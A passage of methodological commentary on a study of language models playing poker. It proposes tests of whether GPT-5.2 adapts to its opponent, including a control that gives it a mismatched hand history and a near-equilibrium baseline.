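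If a model learns about its opponent during an episode, it should do better in later hands than in the first few. The paper and its appendix report how often each model raised, called and folded before the shared cards appeared, averaged over all its opponents, but do not compare early hands with late ones. The researchers have published the full hand histories, so others could make the comparison.

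Comparing GPT-5.2's first 20 hands with its last 20 would detect only large changes. Judging by the model's confidence interval, the difference would have to be about 32 big blinds per 100 hands to be detected reliably across all nine opponents, and about 95 for a single pairing.

Even a clear improvement would be ambiguous, because both players read a growing history. The agent may do better only because its opponent adapted badly or was confused by the longer prompt. If both players adapt equally well, the margin may not change.

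The studies lack a control in which the agent receives another opponent's history. An experimenter could record the first 50 hands that GPT-5.2 plays against GPT-5 mini, then have GPT-5.2 continue against the same opponent with either that record, an equally long record of hands against Claude Opus 4.5, or no record. All players would have neutral aliases. GPT-5 mini would see only the current hand, so that it could not adapt. The software would deal the same mirrored cards in every condition. It would also clear each new hand from GPT-5.2's prompt once the hand ended, so that GPT-5.2 could not use new evidence to correct for the wrong record.

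If GPT-5.2 won more with the true record than with the Claude record, it must have used information specific to GPT-5 mini. If it won equally often and by equal margins with both, its profit would come from generic play or from mistakes that any competent opponent could exploit. Having a near-equilibrium program play the same deals against GPT-5 mini would show how much of the profit a player could make without an opponent model.
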